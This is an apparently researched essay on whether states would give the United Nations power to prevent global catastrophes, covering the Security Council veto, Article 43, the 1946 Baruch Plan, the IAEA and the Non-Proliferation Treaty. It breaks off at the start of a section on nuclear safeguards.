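# Giving the United Nations Power to Prevent Global Catastrophes: When Would States Agree?

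## What power the United Nations has now

The United Nations was founded in 1945 to keep peace among states and now has 193 members. Its founding treaty came into force less than three months after the first use of atomic bombs. Since then, governments have faced a growing number of catastrophic technologies, meaning those whose misuse or failure could kill millions of people or more. Nuclear weapons were the first, but biological and chemical weapons raise the same worry, as does advanced AI more recently. No state can guard against these dangers alone, because the laboratory or arsenal may be in another state's territory. People have therefore repeatedly proposed that states give the United Nations, or a body tied to it, the power to inspect, forbid and punish. Whether states would agree depends partly on what they have already agreed to.

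Most of the United Nations' power is set out in one treaty, the United Nations Charter, which the founders signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. The Charter creates a General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, and a Security Council of fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently, and the Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

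### Who can bind whom

The General Assembly may discuss almost anything, but under Articles 10 to 14 it can mostly only recommend. A state that ignores a recommendation breaks no obligation. If a question calls for action, the Assembly has to refer it to the Security Council, and while the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make a recommendation about it unless the Council asks. The Assembly has more power over money. It sets the budget and each member's share of it, and a state that falls two full years behind on its payments can lose its vote.

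UN members give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf (Article 24). They also agree to carry out its decisions (Article 25). The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. It first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers that these would be inadequate, or if they have already failed, it can use military force by air, sea or land (Article 42). A state cannot use another treaty as an excuse for not complying, because Charter obligations override those under any other treaty (Article 103).

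The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". The Council decides what counts as one, so a dangerous technology could come under Chapter VII even if no war has started.

Some of what the Security Council adopts is only advice. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013) quotes, the International Court of Justice held that judging whether a resolution is binding requires looking at its wording, the debate that led to it and the Charter articles it invokes.

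### What holds the Council back

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the United Nations from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. By default, these include the state's reactors and research laboratories. The same paragraph makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, so the limit does not apply to sanctions or force that the Security Council orders after finding a threat to the peace.

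The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to make a decision. Unless the decision is procedural, Article 27 of the UN Charter also requires the permanent members to concur, which gives each of them a veto. In practice, a permanent member blocks a decision only by voting against it, not by abstaining.

Both parts of the rule applied on Friday, 30 October 2026, when the Council voted on two drafts about Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. An American draft supporting Moroccan sovereignty won eleven votes, two more than it needed, but failed because Russia voted against it, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). Russia's own draft, which would have extended the UN peacekeeping mission there for a year, got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed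 Western Sahara are defeated* (2026) reports that the United States did not have to use its veto because the draft fell short of nine votes. The mission's mandate ran out the next day.

By 7 April 2026, the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes and blocked 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 156, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18. The United Kingdom and France have cast none since 1990. Sixty vetoes concerned membership applications, and the other 260 concerned peace and security. The totals probably understate the veto's effect, since governments often drop drafts they expect one of the five to block.

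Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but chiefly in votes on peaceful settlement. A permanent member may vote on sanctions or force even when it is a party to the dispute. So the Council cannot use Chapter VII against any of the five permanent members, or against a state that one of them protects. Together, the five own nearly all the world's nuclear weapons.

This kind of protection can extend to quite modest powers. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitored nuclear sanctions on Iran, although eleven Security Council members voted for it. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia objected on legal grounds, arguing that the underlying resolution had expired in October 2025.

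Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto. It can debate the veto but cannot override it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. Many states want the veto limited or abolished. The veto also applies to the choice of the next Secretary-General, over which the Council is deadlocked.

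### The army that never arrived

Article 42 lets the Council use force, but the Council has no soldiers. The founders meant member states to supply them. Under Article 43, every member undertakes to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available when the Council calls for them, on terms to be set out in special agreements. No state has ever signed such an agreement.

The one serious attempt to put Article 43 into effect began in February 1946, when the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, which consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, to work out how it should operate. In April 1947 the Committee submitted 41 draft articles, 25 of which its five delegations had agreed on. They disagreed over what each of the five should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted each to send forces of the same overall strength, with the same mix of land, sea and air forces. The other four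 wanted "comparable" contributions, under which one country might send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. The Council could not agree on the draft article about contributions, never reached the remaining disputed ones, and last discussed the plan on 15 July 1947, according to *Article 43*, the United Nations' own legal record.

Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, attributes the failure mainly to the Cold War. Moscow feared that unequal contributions would favour its Western rivals, and that troops stationed at overseas bases would help to encircle it. Levin also mentions that states did not want to surrender control of their own armed forces. That would be a sovereignty cost, meaning the freedom of action, secrecy or advantage a state loses by accepting outside authority. This second explanation fits later events rather well. When the Cold War ended,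 Russia and at least five other states spoke in favour of Article 43, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed it as an option. The United States and the United Kingdom were hesitant, and the Council again did not act.

The Council instead authorizes enforcement operations by willing states, which bring their own troops and keep command of them. Levin counts three such operations, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. Someone has to negotiate for troops anew for each enforcement operation and each peacekeeping mission. On Levin's reading, Article 43 is probably still legally valid, and the Council could open talks by a procedural vote that nobody can veto. Each state that promised troops would still have to ratify its own agreement.

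### A ladder of powers

"Power" can mean anything from asking a government for statistics to bombing its airfields, so it helps to divide it into steps. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) distinguish eight types of authority that states grant to international bodies. A simpler scale of six steps, ordered by how much each limits a state's freedom, is enough for comparing institutions.

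| Step | An existing body | What it can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | UN Economic and Social Council | Start studies and arrange for regular reports from states | It cannot search for what a state leaves out |
| Setting standards | International Maritime Organization | Adopt rules on ship safety and pollution by majority vote | A state can refuse a new rule |
| Inspecting | International Atomic Energy Agency | Apply safeguards: accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons | It needs the state's agreement to inspect |
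| Judging violations | International Court of Justice | Give binding judgments in disputes between states | It needs the states' consent to hear a case, and has no means of enforcement |
| Imposing sanctions | Security Council (Article 41) | Order every member to cut trade or other ties | One veto stops it |
| Using force | Security Council (Article 42) | Authorize military action | One veto stops it, and the troops are volunteers |

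On the lower four steps, a state is mostly subject only to authority it has accepted by joining a treaty or recognizing a court. Sanctions and force are enforcement powers, which can be used against a state that has not agreed to them in the particular case. Only the Security Council can order them for the whole world.

A body can reach a later step without taking the earlier ones. The International Court of Justice judges disputes but has no inspectors. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can only turn to the Security Council, which had never enforced one of the Court's judgments when Bradley and Kelley wrote in 2008.

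### Delegation and pooling

A state can give up control in two ways. It can delegate, by authorizing an international body to decide or act on its behalf, or it can pool, by deciding jointly with other states through votes that bind even those that voted against. Abbott and Biersteker (2024) point out in *Soft Pooling* that scholars often conflate the two. A government that delegates risks the body's officials pursuing their own agenda, while a government that pools risks being outvoted.

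*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) scored 72 organizations on delegation and pooling for 2010 and found practically no correlation between the two (0.02). The International Maritime Organization is in the top tenth for pooling, because its members decide by simple majority. Since 1972 it has also routinely treated members as having accepted a new rule unless they object in time. Yet it delegates very little, and its staff of about 300 mostly do secretarial work for committees of governments. The Andean Community, a South American bloc, is nearly the reverse. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member state to court, but each government has kept its veto over final decisions.

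The Security Council combines delegation and pooling very unevenly. At any moment 178 of the 193 members have no seat on it, so they have only delegated authority. The ten elected members pool theirs, since a vote can bind them against their will. The five permanent members do little of either. Bradley and Kelley argue that even these five delegate something, because they have given the Council the role of approving uses of force that would otherwise be illegal. That is fair as a point of law, but each of the five can still veto any approval. A world authority without a veto would therefore be quite new for five governments and much less of a change for the other 188.

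### Four legal routes to more power

Amending the Charter is the most thorough way to give the United Nations new powers. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of all members must ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, each stage takes 129 states. Any 65 members, or any one permanent member, can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it. Article 109 also allows a general conference to review the Charter, though none has ever met. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, and the permanent members cannot veto the call. Changes proposed by a two-thirds vote of the conference would still need 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members.

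An amendment that clears this bar binds everyone, including states that opposed it. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* lists only 107 parties to the changes adopted in 1963, which nevertheless took effect for all members. (Many of the states missing from the list joined later and accepted the Charter as it then stood, so the gap is not a measure of dissent.)

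States have amended the Charter on three occasions, which the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* sets out:

- In 1965 the Security Council grew from eleven members to fifteen and the votes it needs rose from seven to nine. The Economic and Social Council grew from 18 members to 27.
- In 1968 the number of Council votes needed to call a review conference also rose from seven to nine.
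- In 1973 the Economic and Social Council doubled to 54.

These amendments all concern seats and vote counts. None gave the organization a new power, and there has been no amendment since. Each took effect 20 to 30 months after the Assembly adopted it, which is not especially slow. The hard part is getting the five permanent members to agree on a change.

The Security Council can adopt a decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter with the votes of only nine of its fifteen members, provided no permanent member votes against it. No parliament has to ratify the decision, and all 193 UN member states must comply. The Council can set up new bodies this way, and it has sometimes laid down rules for every state at once. But it must first find a threat to the peace. If it grants a power for a fixed term, renewing it takes another vote, which any permanent member can veto, as happened with the panel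 on Iran.

States can also write a new treaty that creates its own agency. The Charter sets no minimum number of states for this and no state has a veto, though the drafters usually decide how many must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Such a treaty can give the agency some authority over its members. Bradley and Kelley give the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors can enter a member's territory and the conference of members decides matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the government most determined to build a forbidden weapon has the strongest reason to stay out.

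The remaining route is to widen the mandate of an existing agency. Its members can amend its founding treaty, or the agency can interpret its current mandate more broadly. The majority required depends on the agency. In the International Monetary Fund, some amendments take effect over objections once members with 85 percent of the voting power favour them. In the World Trade Organization, three-quarters of the members can adopt a binding interpretation of the trade agreements. Interpreting a mandate more broadly may need no new ratification, so it is quick but easy to dispute. In 1994 the committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights announced that it could rule on whether states' reservations to that treaty were valid. Several states, including the United States, rejected the claim.

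### Five facts for comparing cases

Attempts to delegate power over dangerous technologies differ in subject, period and legal form, but they can be compared using five facts about each. The UN Charter's enforcement system can be the first case.

- What set it off. This may be a war, an accident or a warning shot, meaning a harmful event, smaller than a catastrophe, that shows a larger one is possible. For the Charter it was the Second World War, together with the record of the League of Nations, which had left each member to carry out sanctions by itself.
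- Whose consent it needed. The Charter required ratification by all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories.
- Which powers states granted. The Security Council got the right to order sanctions and force.
- Which powers they withheld. The five kept themselves out of reach by means of the veto, and no state ever handed over the promised troops.
- What happened at the first serious violation. The big early test came in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and so cast no veto. The Council backed a military response without citing any particular article of the Charter, and states that volunteered troops did the fighting under American command.

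## 1945–1949: the Baruch Plan for atomic energy

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The UN Charter, signed six weeks earlier, did not mention atomic weapons because almost nobody who signed it knew they were being developed. On 15 November the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. They reasoned that the bomb was destructive on a new scale, that there was no adequate defence against it, and that no country could permanently remain the only one to have it. In December the Soviet Union joined the American and British governments in proposing a UN commission on the subject.

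The General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, with seats for the eleven states then on the Security Council and for Canada. Its tasks included proposing how to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and how to protect states that complied from states that cheated. The commission could only make proposals, and these could not take effect unless Washington and Moscow both agreed. Its reports went to the Security Council, where both had a veto, and governments would then have to ratify any resulting treaty.

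### Why inspection alone would fail

The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, which asked five consultants to do the detailed work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public agency that built dams and sold electricity. The physicist among them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, started from the idea most people had first, to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check. The consultants unanimously rejected that idea within eight weeks.

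The trouble was partly technical, because making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb share most of their steps. An inspector who visits a lawful plant therefore has to work out what its owners intend. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium separation plant against theft would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to track where scientists, and probably students, worked.

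The consultants doubted that capable people would become inspectors. Policing other people's laboratories would give them "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind in their knowledge, and they could not look for kinds of factories they did not know about.

The consultants were most concerned about rivalry between countries. If each country ran its own atomic industry, each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. They still thought inspection was vital, but only workable if another measure first left inspectors with much less to check.

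The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed giving the dangerous work to an international agency and forbidding everyone else to do it. If a government opened a uranium mine, nobody would need to establish what the ore was for, because the mine itself would be a violation. The report states, "It is not the motive but the operation which is illegal."

### Dangerous and safe activities

This depends on identifying which operations are dangerous, which the consultants thought physics made possible. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits occur only in special geological conditions. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process.

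They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Four kinds of work therefore went on the forbidden list for states and companies:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the readily fissile form, uranium-235
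- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives.

States and private firms could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. They could even run large power stations, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, if these burned "denatured" fuel, meaning plutonium or uranium-235 mixed with a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Since only dangerous plants could make the fuel, about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

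Denaturing was the weak part of the plan. Scientists questioned it almost as soon as the plan became public, and the Department of State announced in a press notice of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), that bomb-project scientists had met to consider how much safety it gave. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the plans and the negotiations, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that denaturing was speculative and did not work out. The consultants had warned that new methods might make denatured material usable in bombs, and they wanted the agency to keep revising which activities counted as safe. Without denaturing, the licensed power stations would have needed much closer supervision, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

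### An authority that owns the mines

The consultants called their agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, and it would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. It would lease denatured fuel to national power stations, which would give it a contractual right to visit them. Its geologists could enter any region to look for ore. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to let the agency's staff in.

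The Authority's staff would do research and run plants as well as inspect. The consultants expected this to attract good scientists and keep them ahead of anyone trying to cheat. The plan went beyond inspection on the ladder of powers, because the Authority would replace national industries as well as watch them. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no other weapon of the 1940s prompted such a proposal.

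The Authority would not have an army. The consultants accepted that it could not defend a plant against the country where the plant stood, and thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. Instead, they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs and would know that they had to act. The plan was meant to give governments warning, perhaps a year of it, and left them to decide how to respond.

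### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies who was popular in Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the Commission on 14 June, kept the Authority but gave its rules "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The treaty would fix penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
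- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

Under Baruch's proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. He limited this to atomic matters and argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that the Council could not spend those months arguing. Baruch wanted the plan to include enforcement powers, and wanted the five permanent members to pool their authority over them.

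Critics in the United States thought the veto clause would achieve very little. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, who argued in September 1946 that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. A Security Council veto would not stop them. Acheson took much the same view. This argument seems right about force, which the same governments would have had to supply either way, but less clearly right about sanctions, since only the Council can make them compulsory.

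The clause would have required a major concession from the Soviet Union. Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser, recalls in his memoir *A forerunner of the NPT?* that only a year earlier the veto had been a main condition of Soviet membership in the United Nations. Ten of the Commission's twelve members leaned towards the American side, so Moscow could expect to lose most votes.

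### Gromyko's reply: ban the bomb first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with his own draft treaty. As he later summarized it in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), states would promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop making and storing them, and would destroy all existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months, each state would pass laws to punish violators. Gromyko also wanted a committee to study how to prevent harmful uses, but his draft did not provide for international inspection. The Soviet position was that the veto should stay "in any circumstances", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

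Gromyko told the Security Council in 1948 that the ban had to come first, because until states had banned the bomb, inspectors would have nothing to enforce. He answered the objection that a state might break a bare promise by saying that the same was true of any treaty, and states still signed treaties. He regarded the Authority as an international trust that American companies would run.

The Soviet position moved somewhat. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on their cables, shows that Molotov was responding to American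 criticism at the United Nations.

In June 1947 Gromyko gave the details. An International Control Commission would periodically inspect mines and plants, weigh and analyse materials, and investigate suspected violations. It would then recommend action to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. All the mines and plants would stay in national hands. Goldschmidt thought this a real concession and later compared it to the system the International Atomic Energy Agency came to operate. But Lilienthal's consultants had rejected this arrangement, and by then most Western experts at the talks agreed with them.

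### Who gives up what, and when

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. The order mattered because either side might stop halfway. The American plan had roughly four stages. It left the exact timetable to negotiation but required that control of raw materials come first. Acheson's committee expected the design of the bomb to be disclosed last.

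| Stage | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | If the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Some secret theory, so that others can judge the plan | Nothing | A Soviet bomb may come up to a year sooner |
| Survey and control of uranium | Most of its other scientific secrets | The secrecy of its ore deposits, and control of them | Foreigners know Soviet resources, and the United States still has its bombs |
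| International plants | Manufacturing know-how and its big plants | The right to build such plants itself | Each can seize the plants on its soil, but only the United States may have finished bombs |
| Weapons | Its remaining bombs and its bomb laboratory | Nothing more | The American lead is gone, and a race would start from near equality |

The second stage, the survey, was the obstacle. Goldschmidt explains that the Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect itself from an American atomic attack, and that the survey would have brought foreigners into the country years before the United States had to give up its last bomb. Wallace compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi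 and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

Lilienthal's consultants had offered the reassurance that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". That may have been necessary to win over Congress, but it also fairly described what Moscow had to fear.

Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk from the Soviet Union to the United States. The United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union had none to destroy. If Moscow then refused inspection, the Americans would have no bombs and no way of knowing whether the Soviets were building one. The Americans were also bringing their soldiers home from Europe and counting on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army.

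The American concession would have been easier to reverse than the Soviet one. The United States could rebuild its bombs if it kept the plants and the people, but the Soviet Union could not take back what inspectors had learned, such as the location of a uranium mine. The American stockpile was also tiny, about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen two years later by Goldschmidt's count, so the United States could hardly have hidden a significant number. In principle this favoured an early exchange, in which the United States gave up its bombs and the Soviet Union let inspectors in. Neither government proposed one, probably because each thought its own concession, rather than the other's, could lose a war.

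### The vote of 1946 and the test of 1949

By December Baruch wanted a decision. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946) relayed his text to Moscow. The text put the ban on atomic weapons inside the control treaty and asked the permanent members to agree not to use the veto to protect a violator. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report along these lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The margin made no difference because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. Baruch resigned soon after the vote.

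Diplomats kept working out the details of the Authority through 1947. They spent many sessions on whether it should own uranium still in the ground, and decided it should not. On 17 May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

Governments had meanwhile acted on their own. In the summer of 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain. The first Soviet reactor started up six days before the Commission's vote. A few weeks after the vote the British government, which had supported the plan, secretly decided to make its own bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Less than three and a half years earlier, Lilienthal's consultants had estimated that the American position would change profoundly in five to twenty years. The test surprised most American intelligence officers, but it broke no agreement, because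 states had not delegated any authority over atomic energy.

### The case for world government, and Niebuhr's reply

Goldschmidt calls the Authority an "embryo of world government". Some well-known people at the time wanted a full world government. One was Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born writer and publisher, whose book *The Anatomy of Peace* came out shortly before Hiroshima and sold very widely after it. Reves argued that war occurs wherever sovereign powers meet with no law above them. He wrote that cities had fought each other until kingdoms absorbed them, and that nations would keep fighting until a common law applied to all their citizens. In his view, the United Nations left the cause of war in place because it was a league of sovereign states.

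Drawing on Reves's book, which he recommended, Albert Einstein proposed in *The Atlantic* in November 1945 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government with control over all military matters, and that the United States entrust it with the secret of the bomb. He admitted that he feared such a government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the Western powers should pressure the Soviet Union to join an international authority while only America had the bomb, even at some risk of war. In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists publicly replied to Einstein that a world government would be a front for American capitalism. Gromyko was making a similar argument about the Authority in the Security Council.

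The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave the best-known reply in *The Illusion of World Government*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. He thought supporters of world government assumed that the world could have one because it needed one. He argued that people mostly obey a government because they already feel that they belong together, and that police can deal with only a small minority who do not. A constitution may strengthen such a community but cannot create one. The American colonies, for instance, had fought a war together before they wrote theirs. Niebuhr also did not expect fear of the bomb to unite the world, because he knew of no peoples who had united out of fear of each other, though many had united against a common enemy. That same month, twelve Western states signed the North Atlantic Treaty to defend themselves against the Soviet Union.

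Niebuhr's argument is stronger against Einstein than against Lilienthal's consultants. Running uranium mines jointly takes much less shared loyalty than governing the world, and the consultants hoped the work itself would build some. But if their Authority had raised the alarm about a great power, it would have depended on other states to act against that power. Reves could reply that wars would be fought while the world waited for a community to form. The events of 1946 do not show who was right, because no authority was ever created.

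### Why the plan failed

The best-documented explanation for the plan's failure is that the Soviet Union was determined to have a bomb. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. His cables with Molotov are about wording and tactics, with little sign that either man expected an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project. Such a late recollection may be unreliable, and historians have had far less Soviet material to work with than American, but nothing in the cables contradicts it.

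Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, and there is plenty of evidence that Truman would not. Many American officials valued the bomb as a bargaining tool and as a defence of Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium ore to catch up soon, and officials who expected a long lead had little reason to trade it away. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They conclude much the same about the Soviet side.

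The terms Baruch added probably mattered less. The veto clause was easy for Moscow to attack, and Baruch had praised it so highly in public that he could hardly drop it. But the uranium survey and international ownership were already in the consultants' plan before he revised it, and Gromyko in 1947 called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". A more tactful negotiator would have met the same objections.

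The effect of general distrust is harder to separate from the other causes. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet spies had been inside the American bomb project, which made each side less willing to go first. Yet Britain, which trusted the United States far more than the Soviet Union did, also chose to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes to make the plan fail, and doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. They can imagine it succeeding only if something major had been different, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two countries being equally armed.

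Hiroshima turned a scheme that would have seemed absurd in 1944 into official American policy within ten months. It also showed every government what the weapon could do for whoever owned it, and Stalin's crash programme dates from August 1945, the month of the bombing. The harm had fallen on Japan, which had no seat in the United Nations. The great powers whose consent was necessary had seen an atomic bomb win a war, and none had yet suffered from one. Five states renounced the bomb in these years: Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania. All had fought on the losing side, and the victors wrote the promise into their peace treaties in February 1947.

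## From 1953: nuclear inspection and its violators

The Baruch Plan would have made states hand over mines and plants before they received much in return. The next American proposal came on 8 December 1953, in President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material to a new agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The American monopoly was over by then, since the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had both tested atomic bombs. Eisenhower argued that small contributions could start without the suspicion that any plan for worldwide inspection would arouse.

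He also saw an advantage for his own side, writing in his diary two days later that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Molotov, again the Soviet foreign minister, objected in 1954 that reactors would spread the means of making plutonium around the world. Lilienthal's consultants had worried about the same thing in 1946.

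### An agency that inspects what it supplies

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. It needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so no single government could block it.

The agency's statute gives inspectors broad rights. They may go to "all places" at all times, see all data, and question anyone whose job involves safeguarded material. The agency may examine the design of a reactor, approve the way a state reprocesses used fuel, and require it to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency. But these rights apply only where the agency assists a project or a state has asked for safeguards. The statute also commits the agency to respect "the sovereign rights of States". Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic programme,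 complained during the negotiations that poor countries in need of help would face inspection while countries with their own military programmes escaped it.

A Board of Governors, now with 35 members, runs the agency and decides most matters by simple majority, with no vetoes. Amendments to the statute bind every member once two-thirds have accepted them, though a member that objects may leave. The agency's members therefore pool more authority than the permanent members of the Security Council do, but over a much narrower range of issues.

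The stock of donated material never became important, because states could get fuel directly from the United States or the Soviet Union. The agency had little to inspect in its first years because it had little material to supply.

### 1962: the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came close to nuclear war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove the missiles under United Nations supervision. Although the superpowers had agreed to inspection, Fidel Castro refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba, so American aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of departing ships instead.

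The crisis led to two agreements in the summer of 1963. The first set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline", to prevent misunderstandings. The second, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because these were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Khrushchev would accept at most three. Each side could monitor the remaining ban from outside the other's territory, so neither agreement gave an international body any power.

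Latin American governments went further in 1967 by signing the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region, requires IAEA safeguards and created a regional agency to oversee it. They had seen how a small country could become a nuclear target by hosting another country's missiles, and most of them had no weapons programme to give up.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded

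France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy had said in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prevent this, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a treaty. In the preamble to the final text, the parties state that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

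The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states had ratified it. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return they received:

- a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise of help with it
- a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament
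- the same renunciation, under inspection, from neighbours that joined.

The last probably mattered most to many governments. The disarmament promise has no deadline, and no inspectors check whether the nuclear powers are keeping it.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers only the five permanent members of the Security Council. These states do not have to accept safeguards. The legal reason was that inspectors look for material going into weapons, and these states were allowed to make weapons. The political reason was that the superpowers wrote the draft, and neither would have opened its weapons plants to foreigners.

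West Germany, Italy and Japan objected that inspection would burden their industries and expose trade secrets while their competitors went uninspected. In response, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants, and eventually all five nuclear powers made voluntary offers. They gave up little by doing so, since each government lists the plants it is willing to open and can withdraw material from safeguards. The agency's conclusions for 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, cover only "selected facilities" in the five countries. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular items.

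Any party may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the Security Council but does not need the Council's permission.

### Counting kilograms

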